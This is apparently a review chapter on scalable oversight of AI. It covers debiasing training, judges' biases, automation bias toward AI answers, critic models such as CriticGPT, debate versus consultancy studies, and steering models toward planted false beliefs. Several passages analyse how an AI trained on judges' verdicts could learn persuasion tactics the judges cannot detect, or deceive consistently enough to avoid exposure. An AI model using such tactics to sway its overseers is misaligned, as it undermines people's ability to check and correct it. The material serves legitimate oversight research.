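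### An unannounced test

People may resist bias on a test they know is about bias, then forget to do so afterwards. Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge (2019), in *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field*, examined this with 290 graduate business students in Paris. The students played the first of the two games, which their school offered as free training in managerial decision-making. Before or after playing, they also worked through a business case in one of their ordinary classes, without being told that the two were connected.

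In the case, each student runs a motor-racing team and must decide whether to race or withdraw. Racing pays well unless the engine fails. One graph shows the temperatures at which engines failed, and it looks inconclusive. A second graph, drawn to a different scale, shows the temperatures of races without a failure. Only a student who compares the two can see that the engine is almost certain to fail in today's cold. The case is modelled on the decision to launch the space shuttle *Challenger*.

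Of the 108 students who hadn't yet trained, 72.2% chose to race, compared with 58.8% of the 182 who had trained an average of 18 days earlier. The paper's abstract reports a 29% reduction, but these figures show a drop of 13.4 percentage points, or 19% of the untrained rate. The usual formula gives a wide 95% confidence interval for the drop, roughly 2 to 24 points. Students who had trained at least six weeks earlier raced slightly more often than those who had trained within the past 11 days (63.2% against 56.8%), but the difference could be due to chance.

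Students picked their own training dates, so the experiment wasn't randomised. Those who trained early scored higher on a short test of whether people stop to question their first answer. More reflective students may simply have signed up sooner, although the game could also have made them more reflective. Sellier and colleagues adjusted for this score, grades and work experience, and the effect remained. They also ran a comparison limited to the 94 students who trained within three days before or after the case, since these students should be more alike. The gap was larger in this group, where 48.0% of trained students chose to race, compared with 72.7% of the others. Selection is therefore not an obvious explanation, but a randomised repeat would be much more convincing.

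For oversight, the bigger problem is that racing was the wrong choice in the study's only case, so a course that only made students more cautious would have produced the same result. One case therefore can't settle the worry about overcorrection, although an article on the website PsyPost argues that the study does so because trained students chose the better option more often. Suppose there had been a second case in which racing was right and 85% of untrained students chose it. If the course had only shifted the criterion c, by the amount that lowers 72.2% to 58.8%, about 75% of trained students would have raced in the second case, and the course would have prevented some good decisions to race as well as some bad ones.

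Sellier and colleagues have evidence against this reading. The written explanations suggest that trained students were less one-sided in testing the idea that they should race, as the game teaches them to be. But trained students were less confident in their decisions, whichever way they decided, as one would expect if they had become more hesitant. Most of them still chose to race after the course.

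### Judges who do it for a living

Trial judges have spent years weighing arguments from two opposing sides. To study how they think, Guthrie, Rachlinski and Wistrich (2007), in *Blinking on the Bench*, gave three short puzzles to trial judges at a conference in Florida. In one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The task is to find the price of the ball. The correct answer is 5 cents, but the answer that comes to mind is 10 cents, which would make the bat $1.10 and the total $1.20.

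Of the 252 judges who answered all three puzzles, 28% got this one right and 69% gave the tempting answer of 10 cents. Those who said 10 cents thought 91% of their colleagues would solve the puzzle, while those who solved it estimated 65%. On average the judges solved 1.23 of the three puzzles, about as many as students at good universities. Their scores were almost unrelated to their years of experience as judges (a correlation of .06).

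Guthrie and colleagues also describe experiments with realistic cases, which are closer to judges' work than puzzles at a conference. In one, 75 judges decided how much to award a teacher who had lost his right arm in an accident. Half of them learned that his lawyer had demanded $10 million during failed settlement talks. They awarded $2.2 million on average, compared with $808,000 from the judges who had heard only that he wanted a significant payment. In another version, the defendant asked for the case to be thrown out because it was worth less than $75,000, the minimum for that court. All but two judges rejected this request as baseless, but the number still lowered their awards. Judges who had ruled on the request awarded about $882,000 on average, compared with about $1,249,000 from those who had not.

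Judges did better on some tasks. One problem concerned a barrel that fell from a warehouse. Workers fasten barrels carelessly once in 1,000 times, and a carelessly fastened barrel falls 90% of the time, compared with 1% for the others. The chance that carelessness caused the fall is therefore

0.001 × 0.9 / (0.001 × 0.9 + 0.999 × 0.01) = 8.3%.

About 40% of judges chose the right range, and about 40% said the chance was above 75%. The judges did better than doctors, fewer than 20% of whom had solved a nearly identical medical problem.

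In another experiment, judges decided whether the police had grounds to search a car. About 28% said yes when they knew that the search had turned up drugs and a murder weapon, and 24% said yes when they didn't know what a search would find. That difference could easily be chance, so the judges seem to have resisted hindsight bias here, although it strongly affected them in an experiment about appeals. Guthrie and colleagues suspect that the detailed law on searches helped by signalling that a hunch wouldn't be enough. If so, clear criteria may protect judges from bias even when experience doesn't.

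These results count against the idea that people become resistant to bias by judging a lot. They don't test debiasing training, because most of these judges had probably never practised against anchoring. Guthrie and colleagues blame poor feedback. They cite an estimate that parties appeal about 20% of federal trial court cases and that higher courts reverse about 3%, so a judge seldom learns of a mistake. Debate training can give judges the feedback that courts lack, but only while they practise on questions with known answers. In real oversight, nobody can tell them which verdicts were wrong, so they are in much the same position as the Florida judges.

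### Checklists that nobody tested

Liu and colleagues cite the courtroom work to support checklists for people who judge AI debates, and write that such measures "successfully reduced variance of adjudications across different judges". Guthrie and colleagues recommend checklists, training in statistics, reviews by other judges, written reasons and more time, but say only that these measures might help. In discussing checklists, they report no trial with judges. Their nearest evidence comes from medicine, where a computerised reminder system reduced the share of unsafe diagnostic work-ups from 45.2% to 32.7%.

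They also point out that judges applying a legal test with many factors sometimes decide on two or three and ignore the rest. Lower variance alone would not be enough for oversight, because if a checklist made every judge count the same misleading clue, they would agree more and still be wrong.

Guthrie and colleagues think the most promising way to keep such influences away from judges is to have one judge run the settlement talks and another decide the damages, so that the second never hears about the $10 million. This resembles moderation more than training, because it changes what reaches the judge instead of relying on the judge's self-control. It works for a number that everybody knows is irrelevant, but a debate judge has to hear the argument itself.

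### What noticing a tactic is worth

The Brown experiment bears more directly on whether awareness protects people who judge AI. After giving their verdicts, the judges said how noticeable any biased debating had been, which side seemed more biased and what kind of bias they had seen. Of those who had read a debate with a tactic, 55% reported some bias, compared with 49% of those who had read a plain debate. Treating these as hits and false alarms gives a d′ of about 0.17, so the judges could barely tell a manipulated debate from a plain one. Only 30% named the side using the tactic, and 11% also named the tactic.

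The people who correctly named the biased debater had voted for that debater less often than the others (48% against 63%). This doesn't show that teaching people to spot tactics would protect them, because participants answered the questions after voting. Someone who has just voted against a debater is probably more inclined to call that debater biased, which would produce the same gap even if noticing the bias had no effect on the vote.

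Even if noticing the tactic made people vote against it, those who noticed it were no more accurate, with 52.3% finding the culprit compared with 51.2% of the others. Suspicion alone would produce this result, because the true side used the tactic as often as the false side did. Suspicion would help if liars used tactics more. For example, if the false side used 80% of the tactics and judges' votes depended only on who used one, judges who sided with the user 63% of the time would be right in 42% of debates, and those who did so 48% of the time would be right in 51%. If honest debaters used most of the tactics, the same suspicion would make judges less accurate.

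Suspicion could also be a useful deterrent. If judges reliably voted against padding, an AI in training would learn not to pad, whichever side it argued. But this only works if judges can recognise padding. When half of them suspect bias in a plain debate, an AI does little to avoid the penalty by writing plainly. Training would then favour whatever looks unbiased to people, which an AI can also learn to imitate.

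Experience didn't help either. Familiarity with a tactic had no measurable effect on whether people voted for the side using it (odds ratio 1.00, 95% interval 0.87 to 1.14). People who said they knew detective stories well were right 42% of the time, compared with 58% of those who said they didn't. These ratings were self-reported, so they may reflect confidence as much as skill. Every judge completed a practice round with immediate feedback before the real debate. There was no comparison group without practice, but one round wasn't enough to make them good at the task.

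### Why the physical evidence may mislead

Judges who focused on physical evidence were more accurate, which seems more hopeful, but seems less so when each story is considered separately. The figures for the last two stories follow from the totals Liu and colleagues report.

| Story | Right, citing physical evidence | Right, citing something else |
|---|---|---|
| Quarterback | 12 of 19 (63%) | 31 of 41 (76%) |
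| Necklace | 29 of 34 (85%) | 4 of 16 (25%) |
| Trophy and briefcase | 2 of 3 | 51 of 129 (40%) |
| All | 43 of 56 (77%) | 86 of 186 (46%) |

Hardly anyone cited physical evidence in the trophy and briefcase stories, which were the hardest. Most of the people in the right-hand column were judging those two stories, which lowers that column's average. Without them, the gap shrinks from 31 points to 16, and all of the remaining gap comes from the necklace story. In the quarterback story, the judges who cited physical evidence did slightly worse.

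In the necklace story, anyone who understood the dented-carpet clue would both name the culprit and mention physical evidence. Teaching people to look for physical evidence would help in stories built like this one, but it might do nothing, or some harm, in a story where the key clue is a lie about the time. The habit also didn't protect people from the tactics, since judges who relied on physical evidence still sided with the debater using the tactic in 31 of 45 cases.

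Judges who based their decision on a contradiction seemed more resistant to the tactics. Of the eight who did so in a debate that used a tactic, only two sided with the debater using it. The habit of looking for contradictions might also carry over to many subjects. But eight people are far too few to support a training programme, and they had all read the quarterback story, which was the easiest.

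### The tactics a course leaves out

Even an effective course can cover only the tactics its designers know about, such as padding, jargon and false dilemmas. An AI trained on the verdicts of the course's graduates gets no reward for these tactics, but it still gets a reward for any other tactic that works on the graduates. Training will therefore favour tactics that nobody has named if they work, even if neither the AI nor its developers intend this.

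Suppose an AI can write plainly or use any one of five tactics, and starts out using these six styles equally often. Each tactic wins 60% of verdicts against a plain answer of the same quality. Judges then take a course that makes them completely immune to four of the five tactics. As in the earlier example of long answers, β measures how hard the AI's training pushes toward reward. The table shows what share of the AI's answers would use a tactic that still works on its judges.

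| β | Untrained judges | Judges immune to four tactics |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88% | 23% |
| 5 | 97% | 60% |
| 10 | over 99% | 92% |

With light training, the course prevents most of the manipulation. With heavy training, it mainly determines which tactic the AI ends up using.

This argument against judge training is strong, but it depends on the remaining tactic being easy for the AI to find. If the AI had started out using the fifth tactic in only one answer in a thousand, the tactic would appear in about 5% of answers at β = 10 and 77% at β = 20. A course that covers the obvious tactics therefore delays the problem, and delays it longer if the remaining tactics are rare or weak. Developers could use that time to look for new tactics and update the course. They would have to find the tactics by comparing verdicts with known answers, since judges are so bad at noticing them.

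Supporters of training can also reply that a good course can teach general habits instead of a list of tactics. Asking what would prove the favoured side wrong, or checking whether anybody has answered an objection, is useful whatever style the debater adopts. The Pittsburgh results on untaught forms of confirmation bias give this reply some support. But an AI can also learn to satisfy judges who have these habits. If judges look for an answer to every objection, the AI does better by supplying one that sounds adequate, and a judge who can't check the subject may not be able to tell whether it is.

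An experiment could settle much of this. Researchers would train judges against some tactics, then test them on tactics the course didn't cover and on plain debates. They would assign the tactics to the true and false sides equally often and report d′ and c separately, so that a rise in suspicion wouldn't be mistaken for better judgement. Based on the size of the effect at Brown, they would need about 500 verdicts in each group to have a good chance of detecting that training had eliminated the influence of the untaught tactics, and about 2,000 to detect that training had halved it. In a second stage, they would train an AI on the trained judges' verdicts and check whether the judges stayed accurate as the AI's arguments changed.

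## Whether machine help sharpens human judgement or brings deference

Judges can also get help while they work. A moderator can flag a doubtful step, a second model can list possible errors, or the judge can question an AI with expertise in the subject. This help may let people find mistakes they would have missed, or it may lead to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output and neglect evidence against it.

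### An early success and a simpler explanation

In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) had people answer hard multiple-choice questions while chatting with an AI assistant that often made mistakes. One set of questions came from school, university and professional exams. The other was about stories of roughly 5,000 words, which people had only five minutes to search.

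| Share of answers right | Exam questions | Story questions |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57% | 49% |
| Model alone, asked directly | 57% | 59% |
| Model alone, best method tried | 66% | 67% |
| People with the model | 75% | 77% |

The results for each set come from only four people. Bowman and colleagues excluded a fifth participant from each because that person did far better unaided than the others (84% on the exam questions, 89% on the stories), and the experiment needed people who knew less than the model. This also removed the people the model was least likely to help. Participants saw the right answer after every question, which can't happen in real oversight, but they improved by only 0.7 points on average between the first and second halves of their work.

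The participants thought it had helped to ask for single facts before asking for an answer, and to restart the chat to see whether the model would contradict itself. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) checked this against the transcripts in *Confirmation bias*. On the exam questions, people sent an average of 4.5 messages when their final answer was right and 5.6 when it was wrong. The gap was wider when the experiment was repeated with a stronger model (3.6 against 5.8). Recchia and colleagues suggest that people answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answer on the rest.

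People could get this result just by accepting the model's answer when they would otherwise guess. Suppose they know the answer to 43% of the exam questions and guess among four choices on the rest. Alone, they would be right 0.43 + 0.57 × 0.25 = 57% of the time, which matches their actual score. If they replace their guesses with the model's answers, which are right 57% of the time, they reach 0.43 + 0.57 × 0.57 = 75%. That matches the result with the model's help, without anyone catching a mistake by the model.

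The match doesn't prove that this is what happened. The model was probably less accurate on the questions people didn't know, which would leave some room for real checking. People may also have talked longer about harder questions, which alone would make long conversations look less successful. The explanation also doesn't fit the stories, which people hadn't had time to read. Participants asked the model for quotations and looked them up in the text, so they could quickly confirm details they couldn't have found on their own in five minutes. The length of these conversations made no difference to their accuracy.

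Answering what you know and deferring to the AI on the rest is a good strategy for an exam but weak oversight, because it catches the AI's errors only on subjects the judge already knows.

### What help has to beat

*Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026), a shorter conference version of the same work, recommends that researchers consider comparing oversight methods with a judge who simply accepts the AI's answer. Such a judge is hard to beat when the AI is usually right.

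Take questions with two possible answers, and let p be the share that the AI gets right. A judge who keeps a share k of the AI's right answers and rejects a share r of its wrong ones is right on pk + (1 − p)r of the questions. Accepting everything gives p. The judge does better only if

r > p(1 − k) / (1 − p).

If the AI is right 75% of the time and the judge keeps 95% of its right answers, the judge must reject more than 0.75 × 0.05 / 0.25 = 15% of the wrong ones to do better than accepting every answer. This threshold rises quickly as the AI becomes more accurate.

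| AI's accuracy | Wrong answers that a judge who keeps 95% of right ones must reject |
|---|---|
| 75% | more than 15% |
| 90% | more than 45% |
| 95% | more than 95% |
| 99% | can't be done |

In the last row, the judge loses almost 5 points by rejecting right answers and could regain at most 1 point by catching every wrong one.

This is the right test for someone who is about to act on the answer, but it is too strict for training. A judge who accepts everything rewards right and wrong answers equally, so the AI learns nothing from the verdicts. But if the judge accepts right answers more often than wrong ones, the AI has some incentive to answer correctly, even when the judge is less accurate overall than the AI.

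### Questioning a model that is usually right

Recchia and colleagues designed their first experiment so that people couldn't rely on what they already knew. The questions covered contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and Lojban, a constructed language. Each of 192 people recruited online got four questions, each with two possible answers. They gave a first estimate, questioned GPT-3.5 for as long as they liked, then gave a final estimate. The researchers had asked the model every question beforehand, and chose each person's four so that it had answered exactly three correctly. Participants knew that the model was right most of the time but not always. Their instructions included the questioning tips from the Bowman experiment. Half of the participants also read an argument for each answer, written by the model, before questioning it.

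People's first estimates were right 55% of the time. After the conversation they were right 71% of the time, still significantly below the model's 75% (p = .007). Those who had read both arguments reached 73% and the others 69%, but this difference could be due to chance.

In the published figures, people were right on 72 of the 192 questions the model got wrong, so they rejected 37.5% of its wrong answers. Their overall accuracy implies that they kept about 82% of its right answers. At that rate, they would have had to reject more than 54% of the wrong answers to be more accurate than if they had always deferred to the model.

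These rates give a d′ of about 0.6, so people had some ability to tell the model's right answers from its wrong ones, but too little to help much. Under the usual bell-curve assumptions, a judge with that d′ and the best possible leaning towards accepting or rejecting answers would be right about 75.3% of the time, by accepting nearly all of them.

Recchia and colleagues read the 72 conversations to see how people had avoided the model's mistake. In 20 of them, the model had switched to arguing for the right answer. In 40, people had got the model to contradict itself, pieced the answer together from several replies, or both. The other 12 included slips and lucky guesses. Looking for contradictions works when a model is confused, but an AI that is consistently mistaken or deceives competently may not contradict itself.

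People who had read the two opposing arguments were more accurate on the questions that the model had got wrong, where help mattered most (p < .001). If the arguments made no difference on the other questions, the 4-point gap in overall accuracy corresponds to a 16-point gap on these. But Recchia and colleagues hadn't planned this analysis, and the same people moved less toward the model's answer in general. A planned test found no sign that the arguments made people better at telling the model's right answers from its wrong ones (p = .48). They may have become more sceptical without becoming more discerning, but then they should also have rejected more right answers, and the researchers didn't find that they did. A larger experiment would be needed to settle the question.

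### Research that raised confidence in wrong answers

Seven minutes of chat per question, with no way to check anything, is a poor model of serious oversight. In their second experiment, Recchia and colleagues paid 106 British freelancers $17.50 a question to research 48 questions each over several weeks. Participants gave an estimate, read GPT-4's written answer, and gave a second estimate. They then searched the web for about 20 minutes without AI tools and gave a final estimate. GPT-4 was again right on 75% of the questions.

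Half of the participants also got a list of six things to look up, which GPT-4 had written to help people check its answer. For example, one question was which of two Lojban sentences meant "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry." GPT-4's answer was the sentence with *klaku*, based on its claim that *krixa*, in the other sentence, meant "scream". The list began with looking up both words.

The people with the list were right 73% of the time and those without it 74% (p = .19). Each had done about 16 hours of research, and on average they scored a point or two lower than they would have by accepting every answer.

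Doing research made people more confident in GPT-4's answer when it was right and, to a lesser extent, when it was wrong. People with the list of things to look up moved toward GPT-4's view as much as people without it when the answer was wrong, and less when it was right. Legal, medical and language experts later reviewed the lists for the 12 questions GPT-4 had got wrong, and thought only 39% of the suggestions were likely to steer a non-expert toward the right answer.

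Recchia and colleagues see confirmation bias in participants' notes, which may explain what went wrong. One participant wrote that there was "no information which specifically disputed the answer provided by AI" and concluded that the AI must be right. The researchers think people believed the AI was probably right, searched, found support for some of its claims, and counted that as support for its conclusion.

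Another explanation is that the questions themselves were misleading, and would have led anyone researching them toward the same wrong answers. Ruling this out would take many people who did the same research without seeing the AI's answer. The study had only ten, who were not part of the random assignment. They were right 73% of the time, so GPT-4's answers gave the others no visible advantage. But their scores varied much more than the others'. Two scored 90% and 88%, higher than all 106 people who had seen the AI's answers, while two others scored 50% and 58%. Seeing the AI's answer may pull everyone toward the AI's own accuracy, which helps weak judges and holds back strong ones. Ten people are too few to establish that, but it would be an important drawback for a developer that had selected the best judges.

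The last 39 participants could earn an extra $15 for each of 45 questions they got right, but they too became more confident in wrong answers. The list slightly lowered accuracy among the first 67 participants (72% with it, 74% without, p = .027) and made no significant difference to accuracy in the later group. The instructions changed along with the pay, so the bonus may not be the reason the later group showed no significant drop.

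Recchia and colleagues limit their conclusions to these simple kinds of help, but they know of no published experiment in which human judges using any oversight method did better than those given only a leading model's argument for its own answer.

### Critics that point out flaws

A critique names a specific flaw, whereas a list of things to look up leaves the judge to find the flaws. Checking a flaw is usually easier than finding one. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, trained models to criticise summaries. One summary described a story as set in a medieval kingdom, and the model's critique was that the summary should have mentioned that the kingdom was in a video game.

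To test whether such critiques help, the researchers had people write misleading summaries, each with a hard-to-spot flaw. Reviewers who could see the model's critiques found the planted flaw 45% of the time, compared with 27% for those working alone. The critiques didn't make reviewers much less careful, since the summary writers considered 71% of the assisted reviewers' criticisms valid, compared with 73% of the others'. But assisted reviewers made more criticisms overall. Valid ones rose from 0.62 to 0.96 per summary, which implies that invalid ones rose from about 0.23 to 0.39.

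Two years later OpenAI applied the idea to code. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into programs written by ChatGPT and describe each one. They used these known bugs to train and test a critic called CriticGPT. In one example, a program was supposed to open files only inside a folder called "safedir", but it checked only whether the file's path started with that name. CriticGPT pointed out that a folder with a similar name would also pass.

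CriticGPT caught many more of the inserted bugs than contractors did, although the contractors had a median of five years' experience with the programming language and spent about 50 minutes on each review. It also reported bugs that didn't exist. Critiques that made more claims caught more real bugs but also included more invented ones. Contractors who started from CriticGPT's comments wrote more complete reviews than contractors working alone. Their reviews were no more complete than CriticGPT's own, but contained fewer invented bugs. These contractors mainly filtered CriticGPT's comments, often deleting them and less often adding their own.

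In another test, McAleese and colleagues ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training answers that a person had already rated flawless, most of which weren't code. When CriticGPT flagged a problem, a second person reviewed the answer with the critique in view, and in 24% of cases agreed that the problem seriously lowered the answer's rating. Second reviewers without critiques lowered the rating that far for only 6% of answers previously rated flawless. These figures don't establish a fourfold improvement in catching errors, because the 24% covers only answers that CriticGPT had flagged. Some reviewers may also have deferred to a critique that sounded right, and without an answer key the test couldn't show how many did.

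Both studies mostly measured how well people found flaws in flawed work, which is r in the test above. The danger is that a persuasive critic reduces k, the right answers that people keep, because a critic that always objects will talk some judges out of accepting sound work. Elasky and colleagues' automated judges avoided this when they checked the critic's objections, but no equally good measurement exists for people.

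McAleese and colleagues also warn that critics may remove some human biases and add new, consistent ones. Reviewers who start from the same critic's comments can all repeat its mistakes.

In more recent designs, software does more to determine what people look at. Shi describes a 2025 interface for training simulated robots and similar agents, in which people compare groups of behaviours instead of two clips. The software sorts the behaviours by similarity, arranges them on a circular chart and suggests which groups to compare next. According to Shi, this saves effort without lowering the quality of the feedback. Shi also proposes interfaces in which language models summarise long outputs and mark possible problems. The GPT-4 lists are a reason to test such suggestions before relying on them, because poor ones can take up time a judge would have spent thinking.

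### People and AI across 106 experiments

The disappointing results fit a wider pattern. Recchia and colleagues summarise a meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) of 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023. On average, people working with an AI did significantly worse than the better of the two alone. Working together tended to help when people were creating content and hurt when they were making decisions. The combination usually beat both the person and the AI when the person was the better of the two, and usually did worse than the AI when the AI was better.

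Judging is a decision task, and scalable oversight is meant for cases where the AI is more capable than the human. Both findings therefore count against this kind of help. But the average result doesn't always hold, since Vaccaro and colleagues found no overall loss or gain in the experiments from 2022 and 2023 alone. The comparison is also demanding, because it uses whichever of the human or the AI does better alone on each task, and in practice nobody may know in advance which that is.

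A person's skill relative to the AI's matters so much because improving on the AI's answers requires knowing when to overrule it. Someone better at the task than the AI often knows this, while someone worse overrules it in the wrong cases.

### Remedies for automation bias

The best-known remedy for deference is to make judges commit to a verdict before they see the AI's. It has some support: Bowman and colleagues report that Bansal and colleagues (2021) found people and AI did worse together when the AI gave its answer and reasons before the person had tried the problem. In the same experiments, simple explanations from an AI generally made people trust it more than they should.

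Everyone in both of Recchia and colleagues' experiments recorded an estimate first, so the experiments can't compare them with people who didn't. The results do show that this step isn't enough to prevent deference, because in the first experiment the typical probability that people gave to the model's answer still rose from 53% to 81%. A first estimate is only worth protecting if it is based on some knowledge, and these people's first estimates were barely better than chance. Recording an estimate first should work best for judges with expertise, but scalable oversight is meant for tasks on which such judges are hard to find.

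| Remedy | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Judge commits before seeing the AI's answer | Better results in Bansal and colleagues' experiments; used but not compared by Recchia and colleagues |
| Judge reads arguments for both answers | No significant overall gain; more accurate where the model was wrong |
| AI suggests what to check | No gain |
| Pay for right answers | Not tested separately from other changes |
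| AI states how uncertain it is | Proposed, but neither of Recchia and colleagues' experiments tried it |
| Judge doesn't learn which answer the AI prefers | Proposed, but neither of Recchia and colleagues' experiments tried it |

The last remedy would remove the cause. Debate makes this possible because two copies of an AI can argue opposite sides without the judge knowing which side the AI believes. But judges can often guess what the AI thinks. Recchia and colleagues give the example of a judge deciding whether an AI is telling the truth when it says that it shares its developers' goals. The judge knows the AI's answer before the debate starts, and probably knows that the AI has been right about most other things.

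Developers could measure how much their own judges defer by mixing answers with planted errors and answers known to be right into the judges' ordinary work. This would give them k and r directly, with and without each kind of help. The main weakness is that planted errors differ from natural ones. The bugs that OpenAI's contractors inserted were more severe on average than the ones ChatGPT made, and harder for people to find.

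## How human judges, automated judges and panels compare

A developer choosing between human and automated judges needs to compare them on the same material. Two studies do this, and their main findings seem to conflict. In one, automated judges outperformed people, while in the other, debate helped people but mostly failed to help the models.

### Claims about COVID-19

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, used 121 true-or-false claims about COVID-19, such as the claim that homemade cloth masks block fewer airborne germs than surgical masks. They recruited 68 people as judges, half with mainstream views about the pandemic and half sceptical of those views. The judges gave a first verdict on a claim, then went through three rounds of either debate between two copies of GPT-4o or consultancy with one copy. The judges could question the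 AIs, which had scientific sources to cite. Debate and consultancy each produced 448 verdicts.

| Share of verdicts right | Debate, before → after | Consultancy, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Mainstream judges | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Sceptical judges | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |

The paper's abstract reports an improvement from debate of 15.2% for mainstream judges and 4.7% for sceptical ones, but these figures are the gaps between final scores in debate and consultancy. Debate raised both groups' scores by about 7 points, and the gap is wider for mainstream judges because consultancy lowered their scores. When a mainstream judge started with the right answer and the consultant argued against it, the judge kept that answer only 39.5% of the time, compared with 60.9% for sceptical judges.

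Rahman and colleagues then had language models judge the same claims. After a debate, plain GPT-4o was right 69.8% of the time and a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, 70.7%, so both were about as accurate as the human judges, who were right 70.1% of the time. GPT-4o did significantly better than the human judges when its prompt gave it a persona copied from one of the human participants, including age, education, politics and views on masks and vaccines. It was then right 78.5% of the time if the debaters also knew the persona and 77.3% if they didn't. The researchers also tested automated judges on claims about climate change, but no people judged those, so the comparison with humans covers only COVID-19.

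It isn't clear why a persona should help. In debates, GPT-4o agreed with the human judge 67.9% of the time without a persona and 66.1% with one, so the persona doesn't seem to work by making the model judge more as people do. The debaters were also copies of GPT-4o, whereas scalable oversight is about judges who are weaker than the debaters.

### Facts about unfamiliar technology

For *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (October 2026), Carro, Mester and colleagues wrote ten questions on each of ten topics that most people know little about, including quantum computers, exoplanets and mirror-image molecules. Each topic also has a general belief that suggests answers to its questions. For example, one question about supersonic aircraft pairs the true statement that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s with the statement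 that it funded exploratory research and then gave up. Someone who thinks that nobody has ever built a working supersonic aircraft will probably choose the second. In the debate, the side defending that statement argued that a government can't ban something that doesn't exist.

Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the debates with no documents to quote. The 507 human participants were split across five conditions, and each judged one question. They stated their general belief, then gave an answer and a confidence rating. After reading the debate or questioning a consultant, they answered again.

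Among the 92 people in the main debate condition, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = .028). Among the 80 in consultancy, it went from 51.3% to 48.8%, although their average confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100.

The debate group's low starting accuracy probably exaggerates its 16-point gain. The other groups all started between 50% and 52%, and people who guess wrong once will often guess right the next time, whatever they read in between. Another 232 people read the same kind of debate and answered again before discussing it with others. With them included, accuracy across all 324 people rose from 48.5% to 58.6%. This 10-point gain is a better estimate of the debates' effect.

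The study also bears on belief bias, which Irving and colleagues had feared would stop judges from listening. In the main debate condition, accuracy rose from 20.0% to 44.4% among people with the wrong general belief, and from 61.7% to 70.2% among people with the right one. The misinformed did listen, but they were still wrong more often than right. These subgroups are small, and neither change was significant on its own.

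### What "no improvement" means for the models

All five commercial models were far more accurate than people both before and after the debate, although the paper's title could suggest that people were the better judges.

| Judge | Right before debate | Right after debate | Right answers given up | Wrong answers corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (324) | 48.5% | 58.6% | 16% | 35% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% | 10% | 18% |
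| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% | 6% | 30% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% | 1% | 43% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | 6% | 62% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | 0% | 43% |

The last two columns follow from the counts of changed answers that Carro and colleagues report. They show why starting accuracy matters so much. Claude Sonnet 4 gave up right answers less often than people did, but it had far more of them to lose. If people had begun at 85.3% and switched at the same rates as before, they would have ended at

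0.853 × 0.84 + 0.147 × 0.35 = 77%,

which is slightly below where Claude Sonnet 4 finished. The contrast between people who gained and a model that lost is therefore partly arithmetic. Claude was also worse than people at correcting its mistakes, though, while GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash were better than people on both counts. Only GPT-5.2's gain was statistically significant.

Three small open models did worse. Their accuracy began between 68% and 74% and fell to 62.8% for Llama-3.1-8B, 58.6% for Qwen2.5-7B and 47.5% for Gemma-3-4B. Only Gemma finished clearly below people. Much of the drop came from the order of the arguments. Llama was right 83.3% of the time when the true side's argument came first and 42.4% when it came second. The researchers showed every debate in both orders, and the final scores average the two.

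Consultancy did no better than debate for Claude Sonnet 4, the only model they tested with both. Its accuracy fell from 84.4% to 76.6%.

### Planting a false belief in a model

Carro and colleagues wanted to test whether debate could change a judge's mind. Models that start out right offer few chances to test this, so the researchers gave the models starting beliefs. In the simplest method, they instructed the model to hold either the true or the false general belief about a topic. In another, the instructions also described a person for the model to play.

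With the small open models they tried altering the model's internal state directly. They had the model answer 50 questions in the role of, say, an astronomer or someone with a lifelong fear of flying, and compared its internal activity with its activity when answering as an ordinary assistant. The average difference gives a direction, v, associated with that role. While the model judges a debate, the software applies the rule

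h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0),

where h is the list of numbers representing the model's state at one layer, ⟨h, v⟩ measures how far that state lies along v, and τ is a minimum. If the state measures 5 and the minimum is 8, the rule adds 3 units of v. If the state is already above 8, the rule does nothing.

Used alone, this hardly worked for false beliefs. Llama and Qwen gave answers that fit the false belief only 34% and 37% of the time. Written instructions worked better, and when all three methods were combined, answers matched the planted belief, true or false, 79% of the time.

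When Claude Sonnet 4 was instructed to hold a belief, debate tended to entrench it. Its accuracy rose from 91.4% to 93.4% with the true belief and fell from 13.1% to 8.1% with the false one, though neither change was significant. With the false belief, GPT-5.2's accuracy also fell, from 16.7% to 5.6%, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's rose from 3.5% to 20.2%.

These results show how a model weighs its instructions against an argument, which matters to anyone who plans to give automated judges personas, but they are much weaker evidence about whether debate corrects a model's real mistakes. Unlike a person who thinks supersonic aircraft don't exist, the model probably has the correct information and has been told to answer as if it didn't. Its prompt asked it to stay true to the assigned perspective and also to change its mind if the debate gave strong enough reasons, so a model that doesn't change its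 answer may be following the first instruction. The mistakes that models made without planted beliefs are a fairer test, but there were only 14 to 30 of them per commercial model.

### Why the two studies differ

GPT-4o judged in both studies, which helps to separate the effect of the model from the effect of the questions. It tied with people on the COVID-19 claims and finished 26 points ahead of them on the technology questions. The technical facts came from public sources that were probably in its training data, and few of the human judges knew them. GPT-4o had less of an advantage on the pandemic claims because people had lived through the events and the researchers had picked claims whose false versions sounded plausible. How a model compares with a person therefore depends heavily on what each already knows, and neither study supports a general ranking of human and automated judges.

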